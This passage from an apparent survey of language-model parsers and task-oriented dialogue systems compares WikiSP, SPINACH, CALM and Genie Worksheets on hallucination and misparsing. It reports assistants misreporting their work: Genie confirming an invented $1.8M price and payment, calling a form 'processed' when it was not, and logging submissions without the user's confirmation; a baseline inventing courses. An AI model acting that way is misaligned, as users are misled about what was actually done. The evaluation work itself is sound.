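These figures assume that GPT-3 takes over every time WikiSP fails, but that happens automatically only when the query returns nothing. If the query returns a wrong answer, the user has to notice. WikiSP failed on 111 development questions, though the researchers judged 13 of those answers reasonable, and another seven queries were sensible but found nothing. If users noticed none of the mistakes, the remaining 91 failures could give them wrong or incomplete answers to up to 20% of all the development questions. The real figure would be lower because some of those 91 queries also returned nothing, but Xu and colleagues do not report how many. They also did not test whether users notice when WikiSP misreads a question.

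Even on the favourable assumption, grounding the answers in Wikidata mostly made them more complete. When asked what Barack Obama has a degree in, GPT-3 answered political science and left out law. Incomplete answers fell by 21 percentage points, while wrong answers fell by 3.4 points, or about 15 of the 454 questions. GPT-3 alone had no access to Wikidata, so the comparison cannot separate the parser's effect from that of the data.

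Labelling an answer as a guess tells users where to check, though it doesn't change the answer. On the same assumption, 24.4% of the answers carry the label, and about 15% of those are wrong, roughly twice GPT-3's error rate over all the questions. A careful user could check one answer in four and trust the rest. The label also lowers the hallucination count by definition, since a labelled guess is not presented as fact. A system could reduce the count to zero by putting "GPT-3 guesses that" before every reply, but this wouldn't help users. The label is informative only because the parser sorts the questions, and it is missing when the system misparses a question and presents a wrong answer as fact.

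### Where the parser went wrong

Wrong or missing entities caused 35% of the 111 failures. Fictional characters were a frequent problem, because Wikidata may have separate entries for the same character in a book and in a film. In another case the parser correctly picked out "allied invasion of France", but the search found no entity by that name.

In a further 17%, the parser used the wrong property. For a question about what Martin Luther King Jr. did in his life, it used "occupation" where the reference query used "movement". In another 5%, the query didn't restrict the type of result. The parser translated "what countries are around Egypt?" into a query for everything that shares a border with Egypt, so the answer included places that are not countries.

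Some facts were not in Wikidata. For "where did Patrick Henry live?", the parser sensibly queried his residence, but Wikidata didn't list one. The reference query used his place of birth, which is arguably a worse reading of the question but does return an answer.

The most troublesome failures are valid queries that answer a different question from the one asked. Asked about the setting of the film *A Bronx Tale*, WikiSP looked up its filming location instead of its narrative location. The places it returned were real, so a check against Wikidata would not catch the mistake.

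### Letting the model look things up

WikiSP has to write its query in one attempt, without seeing what Wikidata contains. *SPINACH* (Liu, Semnani and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with WikiSP, instead uses an agent, a language model that takes a series of actions and sees the result of each. The agent can search for an entity or property, open an entity's page, see examples of a property in use, run a query, or stop. In one of the paper's examples, the model (GPT-4o) wrote a query with an invented entity number. The query failed, so the agent ran simpler ones, opened an entry, found its mistake and corrected it.

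Liu and colleagues also collected 320 harder questions from a forum where people ask for help with Wikidata queries. One user wanted Leonhard Euler's doctoral advisors, their advisors and so on, plus four generations of his students. On the 165 test questions, GPT-4o scored an F1 of 3.9 when it wrote the query directly. WikiSP scored 7.1, even though the researchers gave it the correct entities. SPINACH scored 45.3, but got only 16.4% of the answers exactly right.

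Two later systems also let the model explore the database. *GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025) gives it similar search functions that work with any knowledge base of this type. *SAGA* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) adds a program that checks an entity's properties before the model sees them and removes those that Wikidata declares unsuitable for that type of entity. The table gives F1 on the WikiWebQuestions test set, with GRASP scored on a sample of 200 questions.

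| System | Language model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| WikiSP | LLaMA 7B, trained for the task | 71.9 |
| SPINACH | GPT-4o | 70.3 |
| GRASP | GPT-4.1 | 75.3 |
| Query written directly | gpt-oss-120B | 18.1 |
| SPINACH, as run by Zhang and Tsuda | gpt-oss-120B | 34.4 |
| SAGA | gpt-oss-120B | 51.5 |

The last three rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same model, an open one from OpenAI. Searching clearly helps, but the benefit of the property check is less clear. When Zhang and Tsuda switched it off, SAGA's F1 on these questions fell by only 2.5 points, and switching off either of its other two mechanisms lowered it by even less. Most of the 17-point lead over SPINACH must therefore come from combinations of the three or from other differences between the programs. The check also wrongly removes some properties. On the four datasets where the researchers measured this, only 62%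 of the properties in the reference queries survived the check, although the model could sometimes find a lost property by another route.

SPINACH scored about half as high with gpt-oss-120B as its developers had reported with GPT-4o. The change of model may explain much of the difference, but the two teams also ran the agent two years apart, on a database that changes daily.

### Invented identifiers and wrong ones

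Several studies since WikiSP have counted invented identifiers directly. *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval* (Sharma, Pal and Zouaq, 2025) compared three ways of using GPT-4o on about 6,000 questions. In the first, the model wrote the identifiers from memory. In the second, a search supplied likely identifiers beforehand. In the third, which resembles WikiSP's use of names, the model wrote a name and short description for each entity and property, and a program then looked up the identifiers.

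| | Queries with an invented identifier | Queries with all entities right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from memory | 81.0% | 7.0% | 17.3 |
| Search before writing | 4.9% | 82.3% | 58.9 |
| Lookup after writing | 0.01% | 79.1% | 62.2 |

An identifier counts as invented if it is missing from the researchers' own store, which covers the dataset but not all of Wikidata. Some identifiers that the model wrote from memory may therefore be real even though they were counted as invented. Looking identifiers up afterwards reduced the rate to near zero, largely because the program can choose only from that store. However, this method chose the right entities slightly less often than searching beforehand, and it turned some inventions into misparses.

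The program can also return no answer when no stored entry is close enough to the description. With a different model, Sharma and colleagues found that a stricter threshold caught more unanswerable questions but reduced the number of correct answers to answerable ones.

A model with access to a search may not use it. Walter and Bast found that GPT-4.1 tended to skip the property search and invent properties, even after its queries had failed. In early trials, returning an error message for any identifier that had not come from an earlier search seemed to help. A model can also rely on memory instead of following instructions. In *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025), researchers asked for a query to an imaginary knowledge base, and a model wrote the real Wikidata identifiers it remembered.

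Company databases mostly use SQL, a language that refers to tables and columns by name. A model that has not seen the schema, the list of those tables and columns, has to guess the names. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) reports that 97.6% of the queries GPT-4o-mini wrote without a schema failed because they named something that did not exist. Supplying the schema does not remove every such error. In *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026) tested five models from 2023 to 2025. Conflicts with the schema and misused clauses were the most common errors, and the best model's queries returned the right result 42.8% of the time.

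Newer models make mistakes that are harder to see. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) gave three models the full schema of a retail database and scored them on 99 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 50.5% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 46.5% and GPT-5.4 45.5%. Many wrong queries ran without an error. For example, the stock table held a separate count for every day, and the models often added these counts together, which gave totals about a thousand times too high. A short document explaining such conventions raised all three scores to between 67.7% and 68.7%. The models had only one attempt at each question and could not look at the data first. The researchers work for Cube, which sells software for managing such definitions, but they published their questions and results.

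### Questions that have no valid query

Translating a question into a query assumes that the database can answer it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, tested that assumption on 16 models, including some from autumn 2026. They took 1,800 ordinary database questions and made a flawed version of each, for instance by making it ambiguous or asking about something the database does not record. One flawed question refers to "person with id 5" in a database with no table of persons. A model may silently take "person" to mean "actor" and return a real actor.

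When asked only for SQL, the models noticed 32% of the flaws on average. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed the most, at 49%, and GPT-6.1 Sol noticed 42%. Lin and colleagues then tried two kinds of warning. The "flaws noticed" column covers the flawed questions, and the last column covers the original questions.

| Instruction | Flaws noticed | Valid questions that got a query |
|---|---|---|
| Write SQL | 32% | 99% |
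| The question may contain errors | 67% | 90% |
| The question is flawed | 93% | 52% |

The mild warning helped much more than it hurt, at least on this artificial mix of half flawed and half valid questions. With the warning, the models detected over 90% of contradictions, such as two conditions that cannot both hold, but only 24% of ambiguities. An ambiguous question usually has a valid query for each of its readings, so neither the database nor an error message will show that the model has picked the wrong one.

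## A conventional parser or a language model as parser: a bank assistant and a robot

WikiSP uses a language model to write the query. Commercial assistants have more often used a classifier, a smaller program that assigns each message to one intent from a fixed list. A classifier cannot invent an intent that isn't on the list, but it can pick the wrong one, and it has no correct choice when none of the intents fits.

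### Where fixed lists of intents break down

The dialogue-software company Rasa built intent-based assistants for years before it designed an alternative. Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*. If a bank's assistant has the intents "replace card" and "block card", the message "I lost my wallet" could call for either, but the classifier must choose one. Once there are several hundred intents, developers struggle to remember which messages belong to which intent. Adding an intent can also change how the classifier labels older messages, and this breaks conversations that used to work, because the rest of the program depends on receiving certain intents in a certain order.

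Most of these classifiers also label each message without using the rest of the conversation. "Cancel" gets the same label whether the customer has been discussing a card or a hotel. If the assistant asks "Would you like to proceed?" and the customer agrees, the classifier labels the reply only as a yes, and other code has to work out what the customer agreed to. Developers could train the classifier on whole conversations or add special rules, but according to Bocklisch and colleagues neither is common.

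All of these failures are misparses or gaps in coverage. They may lead an assistant that sends only prewritten replies to answer the wrong question, but they will not make it invent a fact. Fixed intents are also good enough for many requests. Rasa launched the alternative in *Put Next-Gen AI Assistants in Production Today with CALM* (2023), but conceded there that fixed intents work perfectly well for simple cases such as starting a money transfer.

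### A transfer with a correction

The alternative, CALM (Conversational AI with Language Models), keeps the runtime but replaces the classifier with a language model. For each task, the developer writes a "flow", which lists the steps without specifying how the customer might talk. The simplest flow for a transfer is to collect the recipient, collect the amount, and start the transfer. The developer also sets a data type for each slot and writes the assistant's questions.

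When a message arrives, the system does the following:

1. A language model reads the conversation so far, the available flows and the slots still to fill, and writes a few commands.
2. Code validates the commands and updates its record of the conversation.
3. If the customer has strayed from the flow, for example by changing an earlier answer, code adds a ready-made routine for that situation.
4. Code carries out the flow until it needs something else from the customer.

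There are only seven kinds of command. They start or cancel a flow, set a slot, ask which of several flows the customer means, hand over to a person, or deal with small talk and general questions. These examples come from the 2024 paper:

| Situation | Message | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a conversation | "I want to transfer $55 to John" | `StartFlow(transfer_money)`, `SetSlot(recipient, John)`, `SetSlot(amount, 55)` |
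| The assistant has asked whether the customer is flying economy | "sadly" | `SetSlot(economy_class, true)` |
| The customer has already given an amount | "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?" | `SetSlot(amount, 45)`, `StartFlow(check_balance)` |
| The bank has three flows about cards | "card" | `Clarify(freeze_card, unfreeze_card, cancel_card)` |

In a longer example, a customer asks to transfer money, names John as the recipient and gives the amount as $100. Bocklisch and colleagues print only the conversation, but in their format the model would write `StartFlow(transfer_money)`, then `SetSlot(recipient, John)`, then `SetSlot(amount, 100)`. The code asks the customer to confirm a transfer of $100 to John. The customer replies, "Ah, scratch that, I meant $110". A classifier given only this message could find the number but would have little to indicate what it was for. The language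 model is given the whole conversation, so it can write `SetSlot(amount, 110)`. The code changes the amount, tells the customer about the change and asks for confirmation of the new figure. It makes the transfer only after the customer says yes.

Code, not the model, sends the message "Your transfer is complete" when the bank's system reports success, and sends a different message when the transfer fails. This prevents a false report of success, one of the fabrications that *Agent-Diff* labels, unless the bank's system is wrong. The model can start new flows but cannot rewrite the steps of an existing one.

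The model can still write `SetSlot(amount, 1100)`. A data type check would accept that, and so would a balance check if the account held enough money. The confirmation question is the better protection, because the code fills it with the same value it is about to send.

Rasa has since added instructions against invented slot values. The prompts published in its *LLM Command Generators* tell the model to use only information from the user and to avoid placeholders. The prompt for GPT-5.2 also tells it to pass on values that look wrong, because the system will check them later. The model may not follow these instructions, so the checks in code still matter.

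A bank with hundreds of flows cannot fit them all into one prompt. A search therefore picks the flows whose descriptions are closest to the customer's message, 20 by default. The model cannot start a flow that the search leaves out, but in the 2024 experiments the right flow was always among the 20.

### Seventy-one scripted conversations

To test CALM, Bocklisch and colleagues built an assistant for a travel-rewards bank account twice, once with CALM and GPT-4 and once with Rasa's older intent-based method. The assistant could transfer money, order a replacement card, search for hotels and do several other tasks. They ran 71 scripted conversations through both versions. Each script had 2 to 19 turns, and some included customers who corrected themselves, changed the subject or were unclear about what they wanted.

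| | CALM | Intent-based |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations passed | 95.8% (68 of 71) | 47.9% (34 of 71) |
| Lines of code and data | 1,169 | 1,713 |

Most of the gap came from the nine smaller groups of scripts, where the intent-based version passed 12 of 47 conversations and CALM passed 44. In the largest group, the intent-based version passed 22 of 24 and CALM passed all 24.

The developers used the same 71 scripts as a guide while building both versions, so the scores do not show how well either would handle new conversations. More work on the intent-based version would presumably have raised its score, and the fairest reading is that CALM achieved much more for a similar effort. The scripts also varied what customers did but not how they worded it. This may understate CALM's advantage, since language models handle unfamiliar wording well. Bocklisch and colleagues recommend a trial with real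 users for that reason, and warn against relying too heavily on their figures.

The test provides almost no evidence about hallucination. Nobody counted fabrications, and there would have been few if both versions stuck to prewritten replies. The test also lacked an unscaffolded baseline, such as GPT-4 with the same banking tools and no flows. A user study of Genie Worksheets, which also has a runtime, did compare the system with a freer model.

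Rasa came closer to such a comparison in *Cut AI Assistant Costs by 77.8% with Business Logic-Enhanced LLMs* (2024). It took a travel assistant from a tutorial for the toolkit LangGraph and rebuilt it in CALM. Both versions used GPT-4, but the LangGraph version left much more of the decision-making to the model. Rasa held five conversations with the LangGraph version, asking for the same things each time, and only one was free of problems. The assistant offered a hotel stay from 22 April to 20 April, suggested flights in the wrong week, and sometimes booked the wrong flight.

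Rasa reports only that the CALM version passed Rasa's own automated tests. Five conversations with a tutorial program, judged by a company selling the alternative, show that these errors happen, but not how often. The measurements of cost and speed are more useful. CALM cost an average of $0.04 per message and took 2.1 seconds, while the LangGraph version cost $0.10 and took 7.4 seconds.

Zeng and Yan (2025), in *ADL*, take the opposite view, arguing that bots with rigid flow control "will fall apart" when users have more freedom, because no developer can write code for every possible interaction. They prefer to state the bank's rules in ordinary language and let the model follow them, and they rebuilt a retail-banking bot from Rasa's starter pack this way. Their objection is strongest against older bots, where the developer has to script both sides of the conversation. CALM, whose flows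 leave out the customer's side, did well on scripts in which the customer made corrections. Zeng and Yan offer worked examples rather than measurements, and their own language includes a strict type of flow for developers who want one.

Rasa's product now lets developers rely on the language model either more or less. Rasa's *Overview* describes "sub agents", still in beta, which choose their own tools during one step of a flow. Developers can also add a conventional classifier alongside the language model, and Rasa's *Dialogue Understanding* recommends this where a classifier works well, because it is faster and cheaper. If the classifier and the language model choose different flows, the system follows the classifier. By default, it doesn't call the language model once the classifier has started a flow. A classifier that labels "I lost my wallet" as "replace card" with high confidence would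 therefore bring back the old problem.

Amazon's Lex platform is built around intents and slots. AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU* describes an option that adds a language model to help classify intents and fill slots. AWS advises developers to give intents plain names such as "BookFlight", because additions like "Dev" or "Test" can confuse the model.

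### How rewording a template lets fabrication back in

Rasa launched CALM with a guarantee of "zero hallucination". The guarantee depends on the replies and has little to do with the parser. By default, people write every reply in advance, so the assistant sends no generated text. Rasa named two optional exceptions at the time, in which a language model rewords the prewritten replies or writes answers from documents.

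Having a language model reword stock replies makes them less stilted. In one of Rasa's examples, a customer asks to add a partner to a credit card, which the assistant cannot do. The model changes the template's "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" to "Unfortunately, I cannot help you add users to your card." This is more helpful and still true. But a slightly freer rewrite might add that any branch can do it, a claim nobody at the bank had written or checked.

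Rasa's documentation page *Contextual Response Rephraser* lists hallucination and altered meaning among the feature's risks. Once a developer switches the feature on, it rewords Rasa's built-in replies by default, but the developer's own replies only if they are marked for it. The language model that does the rewording normally works from a summary of the conversation written by another model call, so either call can get a detail wrong. Rasa also describes a known fault in which, after the assistant has answered a question from documents, the rephraser may replace the closing offer of further help with a second version of that answer.

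Rewording would do the most harm in a confirmation question. Suppose the slot holds $110 but the model, with the earlier figure still in the conversation, writes "$100" in the question. The customer says yes to $100 and the code sends $110, even though the parse was correct and the runtime worked as intended.

There is little evidence on how often rewording goes wrong. In *Smaller LLMs, Smarter Costs* (2025), Rasa used a language model to judge whether reworded replies kept the facts of the expected ones. Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as a larger OpenAI model when customers cancelled, corrected themselves or switched tasks. In longer conversations with several requests and many facts, the small models tended to elaborate too much, which sometimes changed the meaning. Rasa advises developers to reword only where necessary, such as in small talk.

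Researchers who generate artificial conversations to train dialogue systems have had similar trouble. In *LUCID* (2024), the model's wording failed to follow the system's decision in 1% of cases, and some replies implied that an action was complete before the user had confirmed it. Two other papers report fewer errors after giving the model less to decide. In *SynthDST* (2024), a model that reworded a two-turn templated dialogue in one go invented slot values and mixed up what the user and the system had said. Rewording each turn separately kept the values consistent. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a nutrition chatbot in which Llama 3 8B struggled with templates that were ambiguous out of context. The program already had the intended content of each reply, such as which nutrients and which days, so the developers added it to the instructions and reported fewer hallucinations.

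The language model has much more freedom when it answers from documents. If a customer in the middle of a transfer asks about fees, the parser can issue a command to search the bank's documents. Rasa's *Generative Search* explains that a language model then writes the answer from the passages found, the conversation and the slot values. Rasa again lists hallucination as a risk. An optional check, off by default, tests whether the answer is relevant to the question, but not whether the documents support it. The answer "Transfers are free" is relevant even if the bank charges $2 for them.

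Rasa's *Extractive Search* describes a more cautious setting that turns off text generation and returns the stored answer whose question is most similar to the customer's. The customer then sees only text that the bank has approved. The search can still pick the answer to a different question, such as one about the fee for transfers abroad.

### A robot with two ways to understand an instruction

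CALM's developers compared two complete systems. *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures* (Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues, 2025), a study at Tufts University, better isolates the parser's effect. The robot in the study already had a conventional parser, based on a grammar that specifies how words combine and what the combinations mean. The parser is predictable, and people can inspect its rules, but it cannot handle an instruction like "Can you… um please get mug, no, I mean class… on that table", where the speech recogniser has also misheard "glass" as "class".

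A language model could act as a translator that rewrites the instruction in simple English for the conventional parser, or it could replace that parser and write the formal expression itself. Sarathy and colleagues expected the translator to do at least as well as the replacement parser, in which case it would be the better choice for a robot that people need to trust.

The formal expression has three parts. For "put the red cup on the table", the intent is an instruction rather than a statement. The action is `puton(VAR0, VAR1)`. The remaining terms are descriptions that identify the objects: `cup(VAR0)`, `red(VAR0)`, `table(VAR1)`. The researchers scored each part separately, including whether the action's name was exactly right and how many of the descriptions were correct. They also checked whether the output was in a valid format and whether the variables matched, since a robot that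 attaches "red" to the table will look for the wrong objects.

The researchers started with 300 simple sentences made from templates, such as "put the mug left of the banana". The conventional parser supplied the correct expression for each. GPT-4 then rewrote the sentences to make them polite, casual, hesitant, self-correcting or typical of a non-native speaker, among other styles, and speech software added recognition errors. This produced over 22,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. For each role, the researchers trained Llama-2 models of two sizes, with and without a list of the robot's actions and properties in the prompt.

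The table is calculated from their published scores, and an output counts as right if its variables match. A failed parse counts as an error in all the translator's scores, because only that reading fits the numbers well.

| Model | As parser: right | As parser: wrong | As translator: right | As translator: wrong | As translator: no parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 86.9% | 13.1% | 44.8% | 10.2% | 45.0% |
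| 7B | 89.3% | 10.7% | 53.0% | 11.4% | 35.6% |
| 3B with list | 28.6% | 71.4% | 55.3% | 9.1% | 35.6% |
| 7B with list | 94.3% | 5.7% | 70.4% | 3.8% | 25.8% |

The language model was a much better parser than the conventional one in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the small model with the list. Only 38% of its outputs were valid, and GPT-4 evidently failed to repair many of the rest.

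The translator's main weakness was coverage. The conventional parser could handle all the original sentences, since it had supplied their correct expressions, but many of the language model's rewrites fell outside its grammar. When a rewrite did parse, the result was usually right, about 95% of the time in the best version. A robot that gets no parse can ask the person to repeat the instruction, whereas one that gets a wrong parse may pick up the wrong object. With the larger model and the list, however, the translator misread only slightly fewer instructions than the language-model parser (3.8% compared with 5.7%), and the robot would have to reject a quarter of all instructions to avoid those two errors in a hundred.

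Both designs failed on a second test set of 2,000 instructions, which used actions and properties that were absent from the training data. The best language-model parser named the right action in only 23% of cases, although its output was always well-formed. The translators never led to the right action. Sarathy and colleagues found no clear benefit from the list of available actions, which was meant to solve this problem.

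These 2023 models had narrow training, so newer ones may well make better use of such a list. Sarathy and colleagues propose checking each parse against logical constraints before the robot moves, but they did not test this. They also suggest that the choice depends on what the robot already has. A team can add a translator without altering the existing system, while a team with no grammar may find it easier to train a language model than to write a grammar.

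### Grammars before and after the model

The humanoid robot ARMAR-7, built in Karlsruhe, uses a grammar for some instructions and a language model for others. *Balancing Responsiveness, Reliability, and Flexibility in Natural-Language Robot Interaction* (Birr, Bärmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robot first compares what it hears with a set of fixed patterns. One pattern accepts "bring", "give" or "fetch", then "me the", an object and optionally a place. If the instruction fits a pattern, code extracts the object and any place from it and starts the matching skill.

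If nothing fits, a language model takes over as planner. It calls one of the robot's skills at a time and uses the result to choose what to do next. It can also ask the person a question, or ignore speech that makes no sense or was meant for someone else.

The two components need a shared memory. A person might say "Move one step forward", which matches a pattern, and then "a little further", which doesn't. The model could interpret the second command only if the code had recorded the first. Similarly, when the model asks a question, the person's reply might match a pattern, so the system sends it straight back to the model.

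Birr and colleagues chose this order mainly for speed and predictability, and they report no measurements. Pattern matching can also misparse a request. In an invented example, "Bring me the mug from the Christmas party" fits the pattern above and yields "Christmas party" as the place. A check against the robot's map would catch this error, but the language model would still have to handle the request.

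Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang (2026), in *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models*, put the grammar after the model and did measure the result. Llama-3-8B, which they trained on robot commands, first writes an action and its details in free form. Code then replaces synonyms with standard names and checks the output against a list of actions and the details each allows. "Bringing", for example, can have an object, a destination and a source, among other details. If the output fails the check, the program sends the model an error message and runs it again, up to a fixed limit.

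| | Valid output | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar alone | 71.2% | 21.2% |
| Language model alone | 74.2% | 36.3% |
| Language model, then grammar | 75.8% | 48.5% |

Huo and colleagues write that their process "guarantees" valid commands, yet about a quarter of the combined system's output was invalid. The percentages fit a test set of 66 commands, which would make the combined system's lead only one command for valid output and about eight for exactly correct output. Replacing synonyms with standard names may account for part of the larger lead. The combined system could also retry after an error, while the model alone had one attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the grammar.

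## Task specifications carried out by a runtime: Genie Worksheets

The tests of CALM did not settle how well a language model would do with the same tools and no runtime. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University made a closer comparison with a similar system, Genie Worksheets, in *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets*. As in CALM, a language model reads the user's message and ordinary code chooses the next step. A CALM developer writes out the steps of a task, while a Genie developer lists the information the task needs, much like the fields of a web form. Genie also uses a language model to write every reply, while CALM sends prewritten replies by default.

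### One turn with the course-enrolment assistant

A worksheet is a spreadsheet in which each row describes a field, Genie's term for a slot. The columns give the field's type, a description for the parser, whether the task requires the field, whether the user must confirm it, and any condition for asking about it. For example, an assistant that files support tickets for students asks about enrolment trouble only if the student has chosen "TroubleShoot" as the request type. The worksheet also names the code to run once the required fields have values. Other worksheets describe the databases the assistant can search.

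Suppose a student has asked the course-enrolment assistant for courses with a bearable workload, and the assistant has listed some. The student replies by choosing the course on human-computer interaction (HCI) and asking whether more than 3 units are possible. A classifier that assigns one intent per message would have to drop either the choice or the question. Genie handles it in four steps:

1. A language model receives the current record of the conversation, the assistant's last reply and the new message, but not the earlier messages. It writes changes to the record as lines of Python code and leaves the question about units in English.
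2. A second parser translates the question into a database query. The query language, SUQL, extends SQL so that a query can also search free text, such as student reviews.
3. The runtime updates the record, runs the query and draws up a list of "acts" for the reply. It adds `REPORT(answer)` for the query result. It then looks for values to confirm and tasks to carry out, finds that the number of units is still missing, and adds `ASK(courses_to_take_1, course_units)`.
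4. A language model turns the acts into a reply. It tells the student that the course, HCI 347, can count for as many as 5 units and asks, "Would you like to take it?"

The three other acts are `CONFIRM`, which checks a value with the user, `PROPOSE`, which suggests a new task, and `SAY`, which passes on a sentence from the developer. The runtime always handles the user's question before it asks for the next missing field, so a student can interrupt the form at any point.

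Later messages update the record in the same way. If the student wants a letter grade, the parser writes `course_1.grade_type = "Letter"`, and if the student changes the number of units to 4, it writes `course_1.units = 4`. The grade type stays in the record, so twenty messages later no model has to find it in the conversation.

The last step is the least constrained. The model is prompted to carry out the acts and not make up others, but no program checks the finished reply against the list. Even in this example, the reply matches the list only loosely. The runtime needed the number of units, and the reply asks whether the student would like to take a course they have just chosen.

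### Sixty-two people and three assistants

Joshi and colleagues built assistants for restaurant bookings, support tickets and course enrolment, and recruited 62 people to use them. They randomly assigned each person to either Genie, running on GPT-4 Turbo, or a baseline in which GPT-4 Turbo called the tools itself and decided what to do next. The two looked identical on screen. The table lists the baseline's score before Genie's.

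| | Restaurant bookings | Support tickets | Course enrolment | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing accuracy (Genie only) | 93.8% | 85.8% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Execution accuracy | 50.0% / 88.0% | 58.6% / 80.0% | 79.2% / 89.7% | 65.4% / 86.5% |
| Dialogue-act accuracy | 57.7% / 92.5% | 67.6% / 82.5% | 77.8% / 92.9% | 69.1% / 89.2% |
| Goal completion | 54.5% / 91.6% | 0.0% / 80.0% | 10.0% / 80.0% | 21.8% / 82.8% |

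Parsing accuracy is the share of function calls, database queries and field values that the parser got right. Execution accuracy is the share of an assistant's calls and queries that were correct. Dialogue-act accuracy measures how often the assistant did what the developer's rules required at that point in the conversation. Goal completion is the share of conversations in which the user finished the task with the right details.

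The baseline's completion rates are consistent with 6 successes in 11 restaurant conversations, 0 in 11 about tickets and 1 in 10 about courses. With groups this small, one more success would have raised a rate by 9 or 10 percentage points. The overall gap in goal completion is still far too large to be explained by chance.

Better data does not explain the gap either, because the baseline could search the same databases through the same second parser. This made the comparison much fairer than the one between WikiSP and GPT-3, which had no access to Wikidata. The remaining differences are that in Genie, code chose the next step, the model worked from a compact record, and its instructions arrived turn by turn, whereas the baseline received all its instructions at once. Joshi and colleagues credit both the compact record and the turn-by-turn instructions, but they did not test a version with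 only one of them. Dialogue-act accuracy fell by about 8% over the course of a conversation with Genie and by 43% with the baseline. This would be expected if the record helps the model keep track, though later turns may also involve more rules.

The researchers scored the conversations themselves. For dialogue-act accuracy, they also had to translate the baseline's free replies into Genie's own acts, which leaves room for judgement. Goal completion leaves less room for judgement, but it is a strict measure. In a baseline conversation about tickets that the researchers published as a good example, the student asks how to apply for a leave of absence and gets a detailed answer but never files a ticket, so the conversation presumably counts among the 11 failures.

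Genie's extra structure added fairly little cost and delay, which Joshi and colleagues put at 25%. Parsing took about 1.1 seconds per turn, and writing the reply took 4.3 seconds.

### Hallucinations in both systems

According to Joshi and colleagues, the baseline, a 2024 model with tools, hallucinated in 7 of 10 conversations about courses, 4 of 11 about tickets and 5 of 10 about restaurants, or 16 of 31 in all. They give no matching count for Genie in the main text or appendices, so the study doesn't establish whether Genie hallucinated less often, or by how much. It does show that Genie's users finished far more tasks.

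*Coding Reliable LLM-based Integrated Task and Knowledge Agents with GenieWorksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), another version of the same paper, includes good and bad sample conversations from both systems in its appendices. In one, the baseline recommended courses with generic titles such as "Web Development" and had no course numbers for them, which suggests that it had not searched the catalogue. When the student asked to take CS 224N for the maximum number of units, the baseline entered 5 because that was the "typical" maximum. Genie, asked about the same course in another conversation, reported a maximum of 4.

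Genie's worst sample conversation comes from a user who was trying to trick it. The user booked a table for 87,236 people and asked several times what it would cost. Genie replied that it was working on the figure. The user then suggested $1.8 million, and Genie agreed that this was the anticipated cost. When the user claimed to have sent the money, Genie wrote, "We have received your payment of $1.8M". The parser had read the booking correctly and the runtime had asked for confirmation, but the assistant apparently had no source for the price of a booking, and the model that worded the replies confirmed an invented price and payment.

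Genie also made other false statements in ordinary use. When one student asked about CS 432, Genie said the course had not been in its earlier results, although it had listed the course a few turns before, possibly because the runtime keeps a record of every task but only the most recent database query. Another student said they had handed in a leave-of-absence form the day before. Genie replied that the form "has been processed successfully", when at most it had filed a ticket about the form.

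These are hand-picked conversations, so they don't show how often Genie fabricates. They do show that the missing count isn't zero. Execution accuracy can't replace that count because it covers only the calls an assistant makes. An assistant that invents a course without searching for one makes no wrong call, so its score doesn't drop.

### Misparses and the confirmation question

Parsing errors were most common in the ticket assistant, which has seven task worksheets and 18 conditions, compared with two of each for restaurants. The published shares fit 14 errors:

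| Error in the ticket assistant | Share |
|---|---|
| Searched an irrelevant source, or failed to search | 42.8% |
| Called the wrong function | 21.4% |
| Could not proceed when the user refused to give required information | 21.4% |
| Changed an existing task instead of starting a new one | 14.2% |

With courses, two thirds of the errors involved database questions and one third wrong function calls. With restaurants it was the other way round.

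Genie lets the user catch the parser's mistakes by including its interpretation of the question in each answer. If a student asks for highly rated courses, Genie might reply that it searched for courses with a rating above 4.4. A student who would accept a lower rating can then ask for courses above 4.0, and the parser corrects the query. In a real conversation, a student said "I want to take a CS class", and the parser carried over conditions from earlier in the conversation. Genie reported that it had found no computer science course suitable for a master's degree with between 45 and 60 units. The student saw the mistake and answered, "I just want you to name 3 CS classes". If Genie had said only that it found nothing, the student might have concluded that there were no CS classes.

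The second safeguard is a confirmation question before any action with consequences, such as making a booking. It adds a turn to the conversation and protects against a misparse only if the question states the values. In Genie, a language model writes the question. In two of the published conversations, Genie asked students to confirm all the fields without listing them. One replied "what are the fields?" and the other "what details". Both noticed the omission, but a student in a hurry could have said yes. CALM avoids this failure when code fills the values into a template.

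The safeguard also failed in the conversation about leave. Joshi and colleagues state that Genie confirms all such actions before taking them, but in the transcript it reports two submissions, each with a transaction number, without having asked the student, who had only wanted to know how to apply. Confirmation also does not help when the user agrees to something absurd, such as the booking for 87,236 people, which a maximum party size in the restaurant's code would have prevented.

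The study does not measure how many misparses users caught. Scorers can miss misparses too. *SAGE* (2026), a method for evaluating this kind of assistant, describes a user who asks to book in Oxford. The assistant confirms Cambridge in a fluent reply and never records the number of people. A language model that judges only the transcript may find this acceptable. SAGE instead turns the task's rules into small checks and compares them with what changed in the record after each turn. Showing the judge the record without these checks was not enough, and lowered the scores of judges based on GPT-4.1 by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

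### Which models gained most

Joshi and colleagues also tested Genie on three parts of StarV2, a collection of scripted tasks in which the right next step depends on the user's earlier answers. The score is F1 for choosing the assistant's next act, on a scale from 0 to 100. It measures how well the assistant follows a procedure and doesn't measure whether it invents facts. Each cell gives the score for the model alone, then for the model with Genie.

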